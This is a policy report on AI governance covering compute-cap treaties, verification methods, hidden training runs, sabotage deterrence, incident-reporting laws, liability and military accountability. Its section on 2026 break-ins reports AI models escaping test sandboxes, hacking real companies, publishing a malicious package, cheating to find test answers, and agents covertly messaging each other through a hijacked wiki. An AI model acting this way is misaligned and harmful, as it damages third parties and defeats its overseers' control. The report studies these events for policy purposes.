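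The institutes would often have to decide on weak evidence, since tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, as the UK's institute has acknowledged. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, and Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on it. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. If the results are inconclusive, the model can go ahead under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

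The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. Under Tolga Bilge's tiered draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Developers have already trained dozens of models above 10²⁵ operations, so these caps would stop companies from training models as large as today's, as well as larger ones.

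A halt would be stricter still. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and require anyone with more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place to keep them in a monitored facility. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the cap, so smaller groups of chips could safely go unmonitored for a while.

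The draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that if governments controlled only chips, progress would continue through better algorithms and data. Companies could still offer their existing models. An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could police either kind of treaty, but governments would have to agree on the limit first.

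In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Without such agreements, foreign developers would be free to continue.

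The definition is the bill's weakest part. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that test. The bill's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the sponsors' concern, but nobody can reliably measure it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

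### What one company's delay achieves

A company can slow down without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

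Two months later Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

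*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay's effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is also a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, since the delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment.

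Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026) recommends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout.

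*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and nobody can yet check that model against a real case of automated research.

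Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and suggests that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Six such waits would add only 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each one. Anthropic's measures give companies practice in slowing down, but fall far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

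### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they were to use. The methods a treaty would need most were the least developed.

| Layer | What it can reveal | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips | Engineers could build one soon |
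| Cloud records and power use | That a large cluster is running | Usable now, but imprecise |
| On-chip meter | How much calculation a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
| Inspection | What is inside a known site | Usable now |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Sites and projects nobody declared | In use for other weapons |

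A **chip registry** would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from factory to disposal. This is practical because few factories make such chips (fewer than two dozen could make chips of roughly the required kind in 2023). Location checks like those Congress is considering for exports could then confirm that the chips are where their owners say. But a new registry would start with gaps for chips already sold or smuggled.

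**Data centres and power.** Cloud companies already record chip use, power and network traffic for billing. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But a climate simulation can draw power much as a training run does, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

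**On-chip mechanisms.** A meter built into the chip would count its operations and resist tampering. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were made for debugging and are too easy to tamper with to satisfy a rival state. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a proper meter, and another four years before enough chips had one. If work began in December 2026, enough chips would have meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

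A stronger version is an off-switch, which stops the chip unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Few governments would let a rival shut down chips that their hospitals and banks rely on. Designers have suggested that several governments share control, but no one has worked out the details.

**Proof of training.** During a training run, the developer would regularly save copies of the model weights and a record of the data used. Inspectors would pick some segments of the run and repeat them to check that the results match. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors repeat 30 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%, and they use only 3% of the original computation. Inspectors can use this method to expose a false account of a declared run, but not to rule out a second run elsewhere.

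Inspection visits need no new technology, but they take many people and show only what is happening during the visit. Inspectors permanently on site would see more. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and METR's staff now have similar everyday access at Anthropic. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to answer to someone other than the company or its government.

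AI could also review a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, which would protect trade secrets. Scher points out that the inspectors would need proof that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI.

**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** Spies, satellites and intercepted messages are the main ways to find undeclared sites. Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

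Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%. With 20 employees, it would be 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become less reliable.

### Looking for a hidden training run

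Suppose a government has agreed to stop large training runs but secretly starts one of 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, takes about 2,900 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 4 megawatts.

That is roughly the average demand of 3,000 American homes. A satellite could see the building and its cooling equipment, but many factories and ordinary data centres use as much power. An analyst who already suspected the site might confirm the suspicion, but one searching a whole country would have far too many candidates. The chips would be hard to miss in a complete registry, but smuggled chips wouldn't appear in it. SemiAnalysis's smuggling estimate implies that at least 750,000 restricted chips have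 reached China, and 2,900 chips is less than 0.4% of that total.

A run a hundred times larger would be much easier to find, because over the same 100 days it would need about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts, as much as a large power station supplies. Governments could probably verify a cap on the largest runs with satellites, power data and inspections, but a cap at 10²⁵ would also require good chip records and human sources.

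Algorithmic progress makes hidden runs smaller. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the same model would become much easier to hide:

| When training starts | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| In two years | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 MW |
| In four years | 1.6 × 10²³ | 45 | 0.06 MW |

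After four years the equipment would fit in a few rooms. A treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly to keep up, and each cut would put more universities and small companies under supervision. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the threshold at least once a year. Others cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months, which would be difficult for a treaty body that needed every member's consent.

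Restricting research would slow this decline, but verifying such a restriction is even harder. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for each of about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips. Some ideas work only at large scale, however, and testing them would require clusters that are easier to detect. Scher also guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. An imperfectly enforced ban could still delay the decline considerably if most researchers obeyed it.

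### How earlier agreements dealt with cheating

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements, including a case of suspected cheating or obstruction under each. Four of the arrangements are most relevant to checking compliance.

| Arrangement | Powers | What went wrong | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects sites, reports to the UN Security Council | Iran hid nuclear work | An Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002 |
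| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms | Inspections, satellites, exchange of data | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 | Russia did so openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria used chemical weapons | The attacks had victims and witnesses |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | Defectors exposed it |

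People with inside knowledge or political opponents revealed both hidden programmes. Inspectors then confirmed what Iran had done, but the biological convention had no inspectors. This supports combining inspections with protection for whistleblowers. However, the cases can't show how much inspections reduced cheating, because governments that decided not to cheat left nothing to study.

The IAEA can detect violations but can't punish them, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran agreed to limits and extensive monitoring in 2015, and the IAEA confirmed that it was complying. The United States nevertheless withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An AI agreement could collapse in the same way even if its inspectors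 did everything right.

The START treaties worked for years between rivals, partly because each side could watch the other by satellite and had promised not to interfere with that monitoring. Russia suspended its participation in the last of them, New START, in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, so a comparable AI treaty would start with weaker evidence and depend more on access to sites.

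Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at very short notice, and the other state may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right. Governments may fear that a mistaken accusation would embarrass them or prompt an accusation in return. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they do not require an accusation.

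Concern for secrecy has also prevented verification altogether. The United States rejected a proposal for checks under the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' confidential information, and AI developers would have the same objection. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness as they come to see AI as more dangerous. An AI agreement could also offer its members benefits, such as access to safe models and computing power, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

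### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. No state would try to build superintelligence, because each would know that the others would sabotage its project. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

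The argument's premise is that no major power could tolerate a rival's superintelligence, because the rival would either dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to act, but many may not believe it, and if AI improves gradually, there may never be a moment when the next model seems worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the point when AI begins to improve itself with little human help, but companies already automate part of their research, so no obvious line marks that point.

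Rivals must also be able to detect the project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold disputes that they can, because a state could miss an important advance or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. The largest data centres are easy to find, and spies can recruit people who work in them. But satellite images don't reveal an algorithmic breakthrough, and a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to hide more of its work.

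The next premise is that sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe steps ranging from spying and covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. An attack could interrupt a training run, but in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), researchers at the think tank RAND doubted that a state could count on stopping a rival this way, partly because the rival could spread its project over many places. A copy of the weights in another building would also survive a strike, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly.

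Finally, the threat has to be credible without leading to a wider war. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, on uncertain intelligence and possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and increasing transparency. Those measures would help, but they require much of the cooperation the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

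MAIM is more convincing as a description of what governments might do in desperation than as a plan for stability. Like a treaty, it requires governments to know what their rivals are building. If they can get that information, inspections are a much safer way to use it than sabotage. The fear of sabotage could still give them a reason to negotiate.

### Objections to any limit

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused alone for longer than that. Lifland replies that reducing the risk to a very low level would probably take many years, which makes an agreement with China necessary. On this view, the United States should pause AI research soon to show that it is serious, negotiate, and,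 if China refuses, resume as slowly as it safely can.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether it is depends on what leaders expect from winning. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of racing is 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, and good verification could give both governments that much confidence that the other will hold back.

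But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the other side does. A government that expects to control its superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly, while one that fears losing control has much less to gain from winning. Inspectors can't resolve that disagreement, so the negotiators would need some shared evidence about the danger as well as a way to catch cheating.

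Limits would also delay the medical benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, people will die during a long halt whom better AI would have saved. Supporters of a halt think the risk of extinction outweighs these deaths. One compromise is to keep existing models available and exempt specialised medical systems, but inspectors would then have to check that developers weren't using the exemptions to hide general-purpose research.

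Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments can't contain AI knowledge for long, and that concentrating the technology in a few hands creates single points of failure. They would put more effort into resilience, such as securing computer networks and improving protection against pandemics. Much of that work is worth doing with or without a treaty. It would help least against an AI system that could defeat many defences at once, the scenario that most worries supporters of a halt.

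Enforcement could become oppressive. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, with the caveat that some of its methods may prove undesirable. A government could use the same powers against dissidents or commercial rivals. Limits that apply only to very large training runs would require far less intrusive enforcement than a ban on research, because inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings instead of tens of thousands of people.

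Lifting a halt could also be risky, because developers might make several years' progress in a few months if chip production and small-scale research had continued in the meantime. A treaty would therefore need rules for restarting, such as raising the cap gradually and testing models at each step. Governments would have to agree on those rules before the halt began, when none of them knew who would be ahead at the end of it.

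## Reporting incidents, enforcing duties and assigning liability

Unlike a treaty whose inspectors would look for violations, the AI laws now in force rely mostly on developers to report their own accidents. A series of break-ins by AI models in 2026 was the first real test of these laws.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face after escaping from a test of their hacking ability. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected the test to the outside, then searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

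Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three the company found, and it discovered a fourth in August. In each case, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
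- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

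In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, having concluded that the models explained away evidence that the internet was real and acted recklessly to finish their task. A report written within days of an accident can easily be wrong about the cause, so a reporting law should also require later updates.

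### What developers must report

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and that "property" appears to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition excludes much hacking, so the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

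California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it exceeds the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

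| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, with fines since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Serious harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Four narrow categories, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophe | Essentially the same as California |
| Deadline | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
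| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety agency in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a public safety agency in urgent cases |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The code also requires signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Illinois, which enacted its own law in mid-2026, adopted the same deadlines and fines as New York.

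The fines differ far more than the deadlines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU up to €600 million. If it hid an incident and thought regulators had a 10% chance of finding out, its expected fine would be up to €60 million in the EU, but at most $100,000 for one violation in California. The Californian figure is small compared with what a large company might lose if news of the incident alarmed its customers.

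### Anthropic's incidents under each regime

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

**European Union.** Anthropic signed the code, so if these were serious cybersecurity breaches, its first report was due by 29 July. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This suggests that Anthropic met the deadline or came close, although an informal warning may not have included everything a report requires.

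It is less certain that the duty applied at all. The guidelines give "cyberattacks" as an example of a breach without specifying whether the model must be the attacker or the victim. LawAI argues persuasively that both should count, since the purpose of reporting is to warn regulators about dangerous models. But the Act covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before release. Anthropic ran these tests as pre-release checks, though it had released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 by the time it found the incidents. The case for a duty is weakest for the research model, which was never released. LawAI thinks the duty covers both models in the Hugging Face attack because a released model worked alongside an unreleased one, but Anthropic's research model acted alone.

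The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes deliberate trials, so a court might not apply it to a test that reached the real world by mistake.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and disclosed it on 9 September. Even if it found the incident on 31 August, a five-day deadline would have expired on 5 September, so it should have told the AI Office before it told the public. The January attack also involved an early version of a model, so the same doubt about the exemption applies.

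Anthropic probably did not have to report the first three incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, for which the deadline would have been 8 August. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. An official from that office told legislators that even the larger Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED gives the law's exclusion of safety tests as another reason, but that exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to tests designed to provoke deception. If a model killed someone during a hacking test, the developer would still have to report it.

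New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, its shorter deadline would have been 27 July, but its definition would also have excluded the incidents.

The hacked companies may have had stricter duties than Anthropic. EU data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about most breaches of personal data. A covered company that learned of the attack from Anthropic on 27 July would have had until 30 July to report it.

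### Enforcement so far

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not fined any developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and no fine under SB 53 had become public.

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. If these fail, it can demand documents, test models itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August. The office later sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

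The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. With that theory, the Commission would avoid the dispute over what counts as a serious incident but would still face the one over the research exemption.

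Another OpenAI case shows a weakness of self-reporting. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a case in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

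The AI Office has few people to look for such cases itself. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 staff. A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By December he was planning another order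 so that agencies could start preparing to apply new AI laws before the legislature had passed them, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

LawAI recommends that California require developers to report events such as unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. A developer can recognise these events more easily than it can judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased. But models often get around minor controls in tests, so the state would need a way to keep trivial reports from obscuring important ones.

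LawAI also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony. The Hugging Face case supports this, because the outside researchers OpenAI allowed to investigate could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

Protection from punishment could encourage reporting too. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar rule for AI developers should exclude reckless conduct. Otherwise, a developer could keep running unsafe tests and avoid penalties by reporting each one.

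### Who pays for the damage

A fine goes to the government, so victims have to seek compensation separately. In the United States, they might start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which allows some civil claims as well as prosecution. It mostly covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission, but Anthropic had told Claude to attack a simulation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines whether the law reaches a company whose agent acted on its own. LawAI thinks prosecutors should test the question in court and Congress should extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

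Negligence is a more natural claim, but a victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking for internet access beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and this acknowledgement would help the victim's case. The company that built the test environment might share the blame, so a court might have to divide the damages between it and the developer.

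The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some compensation claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

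The directive would not have helped the companies that Claude hacked, because only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market, so the directive is better suited to a medical chatbot that injures a patient than to a model that escapes from a laboratory.

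The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had complained that the proposal overlapped with the product rules, but a hacked business can't use those rules and must now rely on whichever member state's law applies.

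### War: states and commanders

When armed forces break international law, their state is responsible, even if a soldier exceeded orders. Additional Protocol I also requires the state to pay compensation where appropriate. A state can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software, since its forces chose to use it. But if commanders did everything feasible to verify the target, a mistaken strike that kills civilians may not be a violation.

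Victims also struggle to find a court that will hear their claims. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The makers of today's targeting software would probably have the same protection in American courts.

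Criminal responsibility requires more than a mistake. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to them will be clearly excessive. An officer who approved the strike on the school in Minab while believing it was a military base would have committed neither crime. International courts have sometimes accepted recklessness as enough for similar crimes, which could cover an officer who approved targets without looking at them. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, so prosecutions would depend mainly on national authorities.

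*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for which to hold the commander liable.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons would create cases in which nobody could fairly be blamed. If such a weapon wrongly killed civilians, he says, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that it could make mistakes and couldn't have predicted everything it would do. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who didn't choose the target and couldn't control the choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because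 a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.

One reply is that the commander is responsible for deploying a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict. This argument works if the commander ignored a warning or used the weapon outside its tested limits, but less well if the weapon had passed thorough tests and still failed.

Another reply is that these gaps existed before AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military blamed human and equipment errors and disciplined 16 people, but prosecuted nobody because it judged the attack unintentional. This shows that autonomy isn't the only cause of these gaps, though it hardly justifies creating more of them.

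The gap also seems smaller for officials higher up the chain of command. Suppose a type of drone picks the wrong target once in every 1,000 attacks, and an army uses it in 10,000 attacks. Each mistake surprises the person who launched the drone, but the official who approved the weapon should have expected about ten. It is fair to hold that official responsible for accepting the error rate, and for failing to withdraw the weapon if the real rate turned out to be higher.

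Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That gives the public someone to blame, but a court would be punishing a person who may have done nothing wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

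The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a more practical solution in *War Torts* (2016). States would pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, without proof that any person was at fault. Victims would get compensation, and governments would have a financial reason to buy more reliable weapons. State liability would not send anyone to prison, but prison is a poor response to a death that nobody intended or recklessly caused. The main obstacle is that states would have to accept this liability.

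### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident long before a regulator does. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people, including contractors, who report violations of the AI Act.

SB 53 protects a much smaller group, namely employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Critics quoted by the San Francisco Public Press object that late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer who maintains the company's networks might be the first to notice an escaped model and still not be covered.

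The law's narrow definition of an incident also weakens protection for whistleblowers. Other Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but it was apparently legal not to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack. To be protected, an employee who disclosed it would have had to argue that it revealed a catastrophic danger, and would have risked their career if that argument failed.

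### Insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage would lose no more than $50 billion, so it would have too little reason to prevent a disaster that large. A law could require developers to carry insurance, as American nuclear plants must. Each plant site has about $500 million of private insurance, and a shared industry pool brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

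An insurer could refuse to cover hacking tests unless the developer isolated them from the internet, and could check compliance more often than an understaffed regulator. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has very little loss history. One flawed model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required separate cyber policies to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks, which are among the events that matter most for security.

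The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to deal with disasters too large to insure. When a small accident reveals that a developer took a much larger risk, a court would add damages that reflect the disaster that could have happened. The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of case Weil has in mind. The larger risk is difficult to estimate, however, and a mistake could greatly change the damages. If a court mistook a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss for a 1-in-1,000 chance, the damages would rise from $100 million to $1 billion.

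### Disclosure and secrecy in defence

An incident report can help an attacker as well as a regulator, because it describes how something failed. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and gives the public only anonymised yearly summaries. The concern is much stronger in war. An enemy who learned that a targeting system confuses tankers with missile launchers could park tankers near hospitals.

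If nobody reports a failure in military AI software to its other users, another unit or an ally may repeat it. After serious aircraft accidents, the US Air Force conducts two investigations. A confidential safety investigation encourages witnesses to speak freely so that the service can fix the problem. A separate investigation produces a report that the service can release to the public and that courts can use. Militaries could investigate AI-assisted strikes that kill civilians in the same way. The public report could disclose whether AI was involved and who approved the strike without revealing the software's weaknesses.

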